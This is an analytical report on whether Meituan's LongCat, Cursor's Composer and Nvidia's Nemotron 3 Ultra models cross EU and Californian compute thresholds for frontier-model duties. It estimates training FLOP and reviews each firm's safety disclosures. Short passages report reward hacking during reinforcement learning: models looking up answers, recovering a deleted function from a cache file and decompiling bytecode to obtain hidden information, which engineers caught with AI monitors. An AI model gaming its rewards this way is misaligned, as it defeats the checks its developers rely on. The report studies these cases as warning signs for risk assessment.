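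During those two months outsiders could judge how well Owl Alpha wrote code but could not connect it to a delivery company. The EU's definition of a provider refers to a company that markets a model under its own name or trademark, so a lawyer might argue that Meituan became the provider only when it put its name to the model. That defence would be risky, because the deadline for notifying the Commission depends on when the model meets the compute threshold.

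LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token. It was the largest model so far to be trained entirely on Chinese-made chips, according to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026). Meituan released the weights (the trained parameters) for free commercial use in early July, as China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) reported. LongCat-2.5 followed on 2 November with the same parameter counts and can also process images, according to 每日经济新闻's *美团技术团队发布LongCat-2.5* (2026) and other Chinese outlets.

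### The estimate at 10^25

The inputs for LongCat-2.0 come from Meituan's model card, the page of technical facts that accompanies the weights. In Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the company gives about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.8 × 10^10) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP

This is less than 1% above the EU's threshold and about a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Rounding alone could put the model below the EU's threshold, because "about 48 billion" could mean 47.5 billion. The xyzlabs newsletter article *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* gives the training data as more than 30 trillion tokens. A reader who put 30 trillion into the formula would conclude that the model was safely below the EU's threshold.

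| Inputs | Estimate (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 billion active parameters, 35 trillion tokens | 1.01 × 10^25 | yes |
| 47.5 billion active parameters, 35 trillion tokens | 9.98 × 10^24 | no |
| 48 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 8.6 × 10^24 | no |
| First row plus 7%, the formula's shortfall for Llama 3.1 405B | 1.08 × 10^25 | yes |
| First row, if post-training made up 10 to 20% of the total | 1.12 to 1.26 × 10^25 | yes |
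| All 1.6 trillion parameters, 35 trillion tokens (a mistake) | 3.4 × 10^26 | yes |

With the Commission's 30% margin of error, the estimate ranges from about 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25, but most of the corrections would raise it. Meituan trained on "more than" 35 trillion tokens, and the formula leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text to one another. That computation grows when a model trains on million-token passages, as this one did. The EU's total also includes post-training. LongCat-2.0 is therefore more likely to be above the threshold than below it.

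The other method, counting machines, supports the same conclusion. Meituan used "over 50K AI ASICs" (chips specialised for AI) for pre-training, according to the launch post quoted in eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0*. Pre-training lasted more than a month, according to Tabbit's summary of the same post. Meituan has not named the chip, but it credited its use of a Huawei communication library for stable training, Shen (2026) reported in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*. Many infer that the chips were in the class of Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to xyzlabs.

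Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 8 × 10^14 operations per second, about four fifths of an Nvidia H100's, and that 50,000 of them ran for 35 days at 30% utilisation:

50,000 × (3.02 × 10^6) × (8 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

At half that chip speed the result is 1.8 × 10^25. Both figures lie between the EU and Californian thresholds, but they are about two to four times the estimate from the model's design. The two methods would agree if utilisation were only 8% for the faster chip or 17% for the slower one. Some of the chips may have stood idle or done other work, or Meituan may have used more compute than the simple formula captures, but only someone with access to the company's logs could tell which.

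The model card gives the machine time for pre-training as "millions of accelerator-days", which roughly fits a run of this size. Running 50,000 chips for 35 days takes 1.75 million accelerator-days, or 42 million accelerator-hours, and a slightly larger cluster or longer run would exceed 2 million days. An outsider who misread the unit as hours, and assumed five million of them on the faster chip, would calculate 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold.

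LongCat-2.5's training compute is harder to estimate. Beijing News reporter 秦 (2026) writes in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* that Meituan trained the model on several trillion tokens in a stage between pre-training and post-training. If the company started from LongCat-2.0's weights, each trillion tokens added about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP to a total already at the EU threshold.

Reinforcement learning would add more compute to the total. According to *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, the model attempts many software tasks in this stage, and the training system discards any group of attempts that all succeed or all fail because it cannot learn from them. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic training examples that a company later discards, so the compute used for these discarded attempts probably counts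 too.

### How capable the models are

Almost all the published scores come from Meituan. The table shows some of the scores on the LongCat-2.0 model card. An asterisk marks a figure that Meituan copied from the rival developer's report; Meituan measured the others itself.

| Benchmark | LongCat-2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 59.5 | 58.6* | 69.2* |
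| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 70.8 | 73.8* | 78.9* |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 79.9 | 84.4* | 84.3* |
| GPQA-diamond (advanced science) | 88.9 | 93.6* | 92.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 81.8 | 79.5 | 75.3 |

LongCat-2.0's lead over GPT-5.5 in software repair is under one point, and the two companies may have set up the test differently, so it means little. LongCat-2.0 trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in four of these five tests, mostly by less than ten points.

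Meituan's results for LongCat-2.5 mostly fall between those of Claude Opus 4.8 and the newer Claude Opus 5, according to 秦. 智东西 reports that LongCat-2.5 beat Opus 5 on a few tests, one of which, LongCatClawBench, has Meituan's own model in its name. On a newer version of Terminal-Bench, LongCat-2.5 scored 38.5, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Opus 5. Meituan had already compared LongCat-2.0 with Opus 4.8, so by its own account it was months behind a leading developer. If independent tests confirmed a gap of that size across a wide range of tasks, LongCat-2.5 would meet Brundage and colleagues' definition of a frontier model, which allows a lag of twelve months.

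There is little independent evidence of how capable Meituan's models are. 智东西's reporters asked LongCat-2.5 to turn Amazon's quarterly results into a presentation. They found no wrong figures in a first check, but thought some conclusions were too absolute and some slides too crowded. Tabbit, itself a Meituan product, reports OpenRouter data in which 0.9% of LongCat-2.0's attempts to use software tools failed, but this measures reliability more than intelligence. Meituan said the preview had been among OpenRouter's three most used models, according to Reuters' *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Developers evidently found the preview useful, although it was also free to use.

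### "We will not become a token factory"

On 28 August 2026, two months after the launch, Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, told investors on an earnings call that the company would not become a "token factory", a business that sells the output of AI models in bulk. He said its models and AI products would support its main business by improving the experience of customers and merchants and making the company more efficient. 秦 describes one such product, an assistant named 妙手 that helps restaurant and shop chains analyse their sales and carry out tasks. In one demonstration, LongCat-2.5 detected that a brand's sales had grown by 23.2% while its profit in the same channels had fallen by 1.7%.

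Wang's statement is a plausible account of how Meituan hopes to earn money, but it has no bearing on the model's capabilities. Meituan sells access to LongCat through a programming interface and lets anyone download the weights, so anyone can use it for purposes unrelated to food delivery. The company's engineers wrote on the model card that they had shown they could "conduct frontier-scale training on alternative hardware platforms". Both accounts can be true, but a director who heard only Wang's would have no reason to ask about severe risks.

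The cost of the training run might not have prompted the question either. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier for Nvidia's H100, 42 million chip-hours would cost $84 million, and a slower Chinese chip would probably rent for less. Training alone would leave Meituan far below the $1 billion a year at which Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a developer's duties begin.

Xiaomi is best known for its phones but, like Meituan, also develops AI. Its MiMo team released an AI coding assistant in June 2026, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻.

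### What Meituan has published about severe risks

The card for LongCat-2.0 covers coding, web search, writing, mathematics and science, but it contains no dangerous-capability evaluation and no reference to a safety framework. Meituan writes in the card that it has not comprehensively evaluated the model for every possible use, and that developers should assess its accuracy, safety and fairness before using it in sensitive settings. In effect, Meituan leaves this assessment to developers who know less than it does about how the model was trained. The earlier report on LongCat-Flash has chapters on the model's design, training and deployment, but none on safety.

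Meituan may have run tests that it did not publish. 智东西 reports that "safety defence" was among the aims of LongCat-2.5's post-training. Such training usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what the model could do if it stopped refusing, which matters more once outsiders have the weights and can train the refusals away.

During reinforcement learning, a model can find ways to score well without doing the task, for example by looking up the answer. Frontier laboratories treat this as a warning sign. To guard against it, Meituan's engineers cut off network access, erased the code's version history and had another AI model monitor each attempt from start to finish. They had a practical reason, since a model that cheats in training makes a poor programmer. This suggests that people at a company like Meituan may well see troubling behaviour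 first as a product defect, and fix it without telling anyone responsible for assessing risk.

Completing long software tasks is also the ability that Meituan has worked hardest to improve, and the one closest to what a cyberattack requires. A model's score for repairing software is a good reason to test whether it can break into a network, though the score does not show that it can.

### Free weights and the EU's duties

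Meituan released both models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell them. 第一财经's *美团LongCat-2.5开源* (2026) dates the release of LongCat-2.5's weights to 10 November. A model that is given away can still fall under the AI Act, because Recital 97 lists direct download among the ways of placing a model on the market, and a company can place a model on the market without charging for it.

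If LongCat-2.0 is below 10^25 FLOP and its release meets the Commission's conditions for open-source models, Meituan needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but it is exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the EU. Above 10^25 FLOP, it loses those exemptions and must also meet the stricter duties. The difference between 47.5 and 48 billion active parameters could decide which rules apply. Meituan launched the model after August 2025, so it does not get the extra time that the Act allows for older models.

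Meituan could have done this calculation before training began. The card for LongCat-2.0 does not mention a notice to the Commission, but Meituan may still have sent one, since companies need not announce them publicly. It could also have notified the Commission and contested the classification. LongCat-2.0's lower scores than Opus 4.8 would support that case, but publicity about LongCat-2.5 beating Opus 5 would weaken the same argument for the newer model.

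Some of the stricter duties fit a free model badly. Meituan cannot protect weights from theft after publishing them, or recall copies if later testing reveals a dangerous ability, so testing before release matters more than for a model kept on the company's own servers. The model's size limits who can run it. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.6 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. The download page for LongCat-2.0 recorded 1,479 downloads in one month, which is few for a public model, but a group with its own cluster needs only one download to run it.

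Anyone who downloads the model may also train it further. Under the EU's one-third rule, another company could add about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP before regulators would presume that it had become a provider. That is enough to train the whole model on nearly 12 trillion more tokens, and slightly more compute than Meituan used for the main training run of LongCat-Flash.

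## Cursor: a coding tool company that outgrew the model it started from

Companies that adapt somebody else's model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Cursor, an American company that sells a code editor, looks like an exception. In March 2026 it released a model it had made by training a Chinese model much further. By August it had helped train a general model from scratch and had become part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

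### From code editor to Composer 2

Cursor sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI long before it developed its own Composer models, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. When it launched Composer 2, it advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence" and offered the model as evidence that it was a serious AI research laboratory, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Unlike Meituan, Cursor wanted people to see it as an AI developer. Its announcement did not mention that it had built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI.

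A developer known as Fynn identified the base model within hours. Fynn sent the editor's traffic through a proxy, a program that lets its user read messages on their way to a server. The model name in one outgoing request included "kimi-k2p5-rl", which reveals both the base model and the use of reinforcement learning (RL). Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5 and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, admitted that not mentioning the base model had been a mistake. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

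Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That was a good answer to the charge that Cursor had merely repackaged Moonshot's work. It also implied that Cursor had used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used for the base model. The Commission presumes that a modifier becomes a provider at one third of that amount.

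### How Cursor trained it

Cursor later named the base model in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which Rush summarises on the company's site in *A technical report on Composer 2*. The team chose among three open models (Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5) by comparing their knowledge of programming, their ability to keep track of many changes to a file, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. The team deliberately ignored benchmarks of how well the models worked as agents, because those abilities "can drastically change during the RL stage". For the same reason, a risk test on the base model would have been a poor guide to the finished model's risks.

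The first stage was continued pretraining, in which the model keeps learning to predict the next token, as in its original training, but on different data, here mostly code. Cursor used most of this stage's compute on passages of about 32,000 tokens, then moved to passages of up to 256,000 and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on selected coding tasks. To test whether this stage helped, the team gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code then earned higher rewards.

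In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted each problem several times in a simulated Cursor session with the same tools customers have. Each attempt had its own virtual computer with a browser, and Cursor's platform could run hundreds of thousands of these at once in a single cluster. Cursor based the rewards on more than correct code. For instance, it penalised long-winded work on easy tasks and added new rewards to discourage bad habits the model picked up, such as leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments.

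Cursor's team found that the model's average attempt and its best of several attempts both improved during reinforcement learning. This suggests that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before, although some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. New abilities matter legally because the Commission asks whether a modifier has significantly changed the model.

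The scores also point to a significant change. Cursor produced all the figures in this table except Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from the official leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

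CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, so a model trained to suit Cursor's product has an advantage on it. Moonshot reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Measured against that figure, Composer 2 shows almost no improvement. The gain on Terminal-Bench is harder to dismiss, because Composer 2 also beats the 50.8 Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5.

### Working the modifier test

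Moonshot has published enough to estimate the compute behind the base. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model has 32 billion active parameters. Moonshot first trained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text, then continued from a late saved copy with about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

As with LongCat-2.0, the true figure is somewhat higher, but Kimi K2.5 was probably still below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Another company could add about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the base model's training compute, before the presumption applied.

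In May Cursor released Composer 2.5, which it had trained from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. This time 85% of the compute was Cursor's own, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. With the two percentages, the estimates are:

| Model | Share from the base | Base (FLOP) | Added by Cursor (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 25% | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
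| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 5.8 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

On these figures, Cursor added nine times the permitted third for Composer 2 and seventeen times for Composer 2.5. Each model's total training compute is above 10^25 FLOP and below California's threshold of 10^26. Cursor's own contribution is above 10^25 in each case, so excluding Moonshot's share would not bring either model below that level.

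The estimates assume that "the base" includes both of Moonshot's runs, as it evidently does for Composer 2.5. Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5 review 2026* describes a chart in which Cursor assigned 7.5% of the compute to Kimi K2 and another 7.5% to Kimi K2.5, which fits two runs of 15 trillion tokens each. Robinson may have used a different definition for the "quarter" figure.

They also assume that Cursor's percentages refer to FLOP, which is more doubtful. To use three times the compute of the base, Cursor would have had to process the equivalent of 90 trillion training tokens. Reinforcement learning does use many tokens, because the model writes many long attempts at each problem, but 90 trillion is a lot for a company known for its editor. Robinson may have meant chip time, and chips often sit idle during reinforcement learning while they wait for attempts to finish. In that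 case, if Cursor's chips did half as many operations per hour as Moonshot's, its contribution to Composer 2 falls to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the total to 1.4 × 10^25.

None of this changes the result of the one-third test. For Cursor to have stayed under that threshold, the base model would have had to supply at least three quarters of the total compute, the reverse of what Robinson said. Composer 2 is closer to the 10^25 threshold, and only Cursor's own records could show which side it fell on.

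If training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP and Cursor offers Composer in the EU, as the German version of its website suggests, Cursor had to notify the Commission. The company could have contested the classification, but it had just told customers that its model matched the most advanced ones, at least for code.

The duties would also have been heavier than those the Commission usually expects of modifiers, who need only document their own changes. That limit makes sense for a summary of training data but not much for a dangerous-capability evaluation, since nobody can test the added training separately from the model. There seems to be little public evidence that Cursor met even the lighter duties. A provider must publish a summary of its training data, but The Batch lists the data Cursor used to further train Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. Cursor may have published a summary that The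 Batch missed.

Cursor's training costs would not have been large enough to cause alarm. At the $14 million per 10^25 FLOP used earlier, its part of Composer 2 would have cost about $24 million and its part of Composer 2.5 about $46 million, while investors valued the company at $29.3 billion.

### The specialist defence

Cursor could argue that the rules don't apply to it at all. Its researchers call Composer 2 a "specialized model" and credit its low running cost to "specializing entirely on coding ability". A lawyer could compare Composer to the speech transcribers that the Commission's guidelines exclude: Cursor trained it for coding, reports only its coding scores and sells it inside a programming tool. The Batch makes a similar argument on commercial grounds, that Cursor "doesn't need a generalist model" but one that solves developers' problems quickly and cheaply.

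The comparison with transcription is weak, because programming involves many kinds of task. Composer 2 can run any command on the computer it is working on, edit files and search the web. Cursor's researchers list answering questions, writing plans and watching over long-running jobs among its common uses. One of their test problems is to find how often a certain fault occurs in 954 saved chat responses, which is data analysis. They also say that many Terminal-Bench tasks, such as computing chess moves, are abstract puzzles and not typical software engineering. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on that benchmark, so by Cursor's own description of the test, the model also does well on tasks outside typical software engineering.

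Composer started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which already had abilities outside coding. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 scored 87.6% on the science test GPQA-Diamond and 96.1% on a 2025 mathematics competition for American school students, and that it can interpret images and video. Heavy training on one subject can make a model forget others, so Composer may have lost some of these abilities. Cursor has not published scores outside coding that would show how much. One of Moonshot's results is mildly relevant. After reinforcement learning on tasks with images, Kimi K2.5's score on GPQA-Diamond, which has no images, rose from 84.3% to 86.4%, though training on code may have a different effect. Cursor could find out by running Moonshot's general tests again on Composer, which would cost very little compared with the training.

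Without such results, the Commission's usual indication would apply, and Composer 2 meets it, with estimated compute about 230 times the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The defence is stronger in California, where the statutory test is whether the developer *designed* the model for generality. But both Composer models were below California's threshold, so Cursor did not need the defence there.

Even if the defence were legally valid, it would be a poor reason to skip risk tests, because specialising a model in coding may increase the risk of cyberattacks without affecting the other severe risks.

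### What Cursor tested

Kimi K2.5 could already find some security flaws. Moonshot tested it on CyberGym, where a model must find a known flaw in real open-source software from a rough description. It scored 41.3, compared with 50.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Cursor then trained it much further on code but published no CyberGym score for the result, so outsiders cannot tell how much this ability improved.

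Neither the *Composer 2 Technical Report* nor *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's announcement of the next model, contains a dangerous-capability evaluation. Besides CursorBench, Cursor built several tests that measure how Composer handles vague requests and interruptions, whether it follows instructions, whether it refrains from editing files when a user only asks a question, and how good its code is. These are all things a paying customer would notice. Misuse comes up in the results only where OpenAI's safety filters made GPT-5.4 refuse five Terminal-Bench tasks, which Cursor's team scored as zero.

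While training Composer 2.5, Cursor's engineers saw behaviour that a risk team would have wanted to know about. They created many practice problems by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to write it again. In one case the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the description of a deleted function from it. In another it decompiled Java bytecode, turning a compiled program back into readable code, to reconstruct the interface of third-party software. Cursor found these cases with AI monitoring tools and presented them as a sign that large-scale reinforcement learning needs more care.

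The model was doing what the rewards encouraged, and nothing suggests that it meant any harm. But people who look for security holes also routinely take apart compiled programs to learn what the makers left out, so the model's behavior was a reason to run a cyber evaluation.

Cursor also restricted internet access from the virtual computers used in training, partly to limit effects on the outside world. On 13 August 2026 it announced that it had earned AIUC-1, a certification for the security and reliability of AI agents. Business customers ask for such assurances before they let an agent work on their code. That concern is different from whether the model could help someone attack a third party.

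### A general model, trained from scratch

In the same post about Composer 2.5, Cursor wrote that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI unit, formerly xAI), using "10x more total compute". According to 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026), Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said at the company's first conference, in June, that the model had 1.5 trillion parameters and that its training had used more than 100,000 GPUs and 10 to 20 times the compute Cursor had used before. He said a shortage of GPU time had held back every earlier Composer model.

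Truell also said that the model was general and not limited to coding. He explained that Cursor wants anyone to be able to build whatever software they like, and that the obstacle is now the rest of an engineering colleague's work, such as using other tools, reading logs, clicking through an interface to test it and explaining what has changed. A company that follows its customers' needs in this way can move from a specialised product to a general model without ever deciding to build AGI. By calling the model general, Truell also gave up the argument that it was too specialised to meet California's definition, just as the compute was reaching a level where that argument would have been useful.

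Cursor did not say what the new compute was 10 times *of*. The table tries the plausible baselines against California's threshold of 10^26.

| Baseline | FLOP | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 alone | 5.8 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Composer 2, total | 2.3 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's part | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 6.5 × 10^26 |
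| Composer 2.5, total | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 7.7 × 10^26 |

The model falls below the threshold only under the lowest baseline, which is the least likely because Cursor published the figure in a post about Composer 2.5. Even if Cursor's percentages measured chip time and its real contribution was half as large, 10 times the total for Composer 2.5 would be 2.2 × 10^26.

An estimate based on the number of chips gives a similar answer. If 100,000 chips were only as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The training was under way when Cursor announced Composer 2.5 in May and complete by the conference in mid-June, so it lasted at least about a month. The number of chips is uncertain, though. SpaceXAI and Cursor released a joint model, Grok 4.5, on 8 July, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*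 reports that it was trained on "tens of thousands" of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. With 50,000 of them, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the run would have passed 10^26 FLOP after 23 days.

Grok 4.5 is probably the model Truell described, since he promised a release within weeks, but neither company seems to have confirmed this. *Model Drop* (handyai) reports that its training included reinforcement learning on finance and legal work as well as software. Its parameter count is unpublished. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* that an internal memo compared the model with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Musk called it "an Opus-class model", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

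### Who had the duties, before and after the sale

Before the sale, Moonshot was the provider of Kimi K2.5, and Cursor was very probably the provider of the two Composer models it had made from Kimi. Slaughter and May note that both the original provider and the modifier may have to comply. If Moonshot had done all the further training itself, it alone would have had to report that the model had passed 10^25. With two companies involved, Moonshot might reasonably think it had stayed below that threshold, while Cursor might think of itself as a customer of an open model.

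The joint model is harder to assign to one company, because Cursor was still separate from SpaceX during training. In April, SpaceX had obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to The Batch. SpaceX announced the purchase in June. When Grok 4.5 came out, Axios described Cursor as already acquired, but Peers more accurately called it a "soon-to-be subsidiary" in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. The sale closed on 14 August, according to *Cursor is now a part of SpaceX* (Cursor, 2026).

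According to the law firm Freshfields, when several companies develop a model together, the provider under EU rules is typically the one that coordinates the work, though it can also be the group as a whole. SpaceXAI is the natural candidate for provider because it supplied the chips and put the model on the market under its own brand. California's statute could more easily cover Cursor. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and Cursor had written in May that "we're training" one. Cursor's lawyers could reply that SpaceXAI was the company using the computing power. But if the run was meant to exceed 10^26 operations, there is a good case that Cursor was a frontier developer in California for about three months before it had a parent company to handle compliance.

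The sale removed much of that uncertainty. SpaceX's revenue is far above California's threshold for a large frontier developer, so any frontier model Cursor now trains falls under the heavier duties. Cursor's earlier obligations in the EU remain, because it is still the provider of Composer 2 and 2.5, even though SpaceX owns it.

Cursor also gained a parent that had published safety documentation before, including model cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. But handyai found that Grok 4.5 had no model card at launch. SpaceXAI may have published the report California requires in another form. If it did not, and the compute estimates above are right, it failed to meet a duty it had good reason to know about.

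## Nvidia: a chip company whose description of itself changed

Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, published rules for frontier models in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025). The document stated that such models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA" and set out what the company would do if one of its models began to look like a frontier model. The rules applied from August 2025, the same month that the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. On 4 June 2026 Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a language model with 550 billion parameters that anyone can download, and described it as "frontier-scale" in its model card (2026).

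### Two meanings of "frontier"

Both descriptions can be accurate. Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as a very capable general-purpose model whose range of tasks is broad and not fixed in advance, and which "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". Under Nvidia's definition, a model as good as the best in the world is not a frontier model, and neither is most of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release. Under the EU's Act, a model only has to *match* the most advanced ones. Nvidia has not defined "frontier-scale", which seems to refer to the model's size.

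Nemotron 3 Ultra clearly fails Nvidia's test. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, gave it 48.2 on an index of ten tests, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*, an article in The Batch. That was the highest score for an open model from an American developer, well above the 33.3 of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9. Nvidia's own comparison, on its developer blog, also shows a model that is competitive with Chinese open models and seldom ahead of all of them:

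| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GLM 5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench (agent productivity) | 91% | 84% | 91% | 89% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (long-term planning) | 33% | 40% | 29% | 30% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 54% | 64% | 67% | 53% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 82% | 77% | 74% | 78% |
| GDPVal-AA (knowledge work) | 1,448 | 1,594 | 1,508 | 1,192 |

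Meituan's LongCat-2.0, released the same month, has higher published scores than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on several tests. It scored 70.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against Nemotron's 56.4, and 79.9 on the web-search test BrowseComp, against 44.4. The two companies ran their own tests and may have set them up differently, but the 35-point gap on BrowseComp is hard to explain by setup alone.

Whether Nvidia qualifies is less clear under Brundage and colleagues' definition, which allows a lag of twelve months behind the best models. To find out, Nvidia would have to compare Nemotron 3 Ultra with the best models of June 2025, but its published tables compare it only with newer open models. Nvidia's staff have no reason to make the comparison under the company's own definition, though it would take little effort.

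### How Nvidia rates a model

Simkin and colleagues describe a preliminary assessment, done during product design, that rates each model's risk from MR1 to MR5. The team rates the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy separately, and the highest of the three becomes the model's rating. The table gives some of their examples.

| Rating | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Oversight |
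|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | retail, or no intended industry | object detection, translation | only answers requests | engineers record test results |
| MR2 | manufacturing, finance | text generation | deterministic agent | engineers record test results |
| MR3 | healthcare, transport | molecule discovery | non-deterministic agent | engineers also record safeguards, with periodic review |
| MR4 | defence and security | wide variety of distinct capabilities | autonomous agent with human oversight | detailed assessment; head of the business unit approves |
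| MR5 | none listed | wide variety of undefined capabilities | autonomous agent without user approval | detailed assessment; independent committee approves |

A team could place a language model in several of these rows. It is a text generator, which is MR2, but it also has a wide variety of capabilities, which would make it MR4 if the team calls them "distinct" or MR5 if the team calls them "undefined". The EU's definition of a general-purpose model also uses the word "distinct", so a model could meet it and still get only MR4. The head of a business unit approves MR4 models and is usually also responsible for the unit's sales. At MR5, a body such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee makes the decision instead.

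Simkin and colleagues treat MR5 as the rating for frontier models, which is in effect a second definition of the term. Nemotron 3 Ultra is not ahead of every other model, but Nvidia describes it as a "general purpose reasoning and chat model" for agents, chatbots and "other AI-powered applications". That is close to a wide variety of undefined capabilities. An assessor could reasonably conclude that it is a frontier model under the rating table but not under the definition a few paragraphs earlier. Nvidia's policy is to record risk evaluation results in its model cards, but the main card for Nemotron 3 Ultra contains no rating.

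A team may lower a model from MR5 to MR4 by testing it for a narrow use and then using technical controls to prevent any other use, but Nvidia cannot prevent other uses of a model whose weights it gives away.

For models that need a detailed assessment, engineers list the possible hazards and score each one:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, so scores range from 1 to 64. Hazards that are harder to detect or predict score higher. No term measures how many people a hazard would hurt.

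An engineer could rate the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon as very low probability (1), permanent (2), rapid (1), hard to detect (1) and random (2), which gives 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. The same engineer could rate a shop chatbot's frequent errors about the returns policy as highly probable (4), transient (0.5), instantaneous (2), easy to detect (0.5) and uniform (1), which gives 4 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 15. These ratings are invented, and other assessors would choose different ones, but Simkin and colleagues intend the scores to be compared like this across models and types of risk. In their example, the disinformation score falls from 49 to 5 after Nvidia adds safeguards. The formula cannot produce 49 (the nearest possible score is 48), so the example probably does not come from a real assessment.

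Nvidia's rules cover products that become riskier. Teams are supposed to review their assessments periodically and repeat them when the technology matures or they significantly modify a component. If the rating rises, the stricter oversight applies before they release the new version. For example, if Nvidia adapted a navigation model for defence, the model would move from MR3 to MR4 and need approval from the head of the business unit.

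If a model "shows capabilities of frontier AI models" before release, Nvidia will at first limit access to the weights to essential staff, protect them with strict security, and restrict customers' ability to remove the model's safeguards through further training. Simkin and colleagues name no test score that would trigger these measures. Staff would have to compare the model with others to recognise frontier capabilities, and under the company's own definition they could wait to act until the model was the best in the world.

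The company promised to review the rules regularly, but it does not appear to have published a new version since August 2025. It is unlikely to have forgotten them, since *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on a smaller model in the same family, thanks their first author, Barnaby Simkin, as a contributor. The statement that Nvidia has no frontier models under development may still be true in the sense Simkin and colleagues meant. But an outsider who read it beside the card for Nemotron 3 Ultra would struggle to tell whether Nvidia had reconsidered the question or left the text alone.

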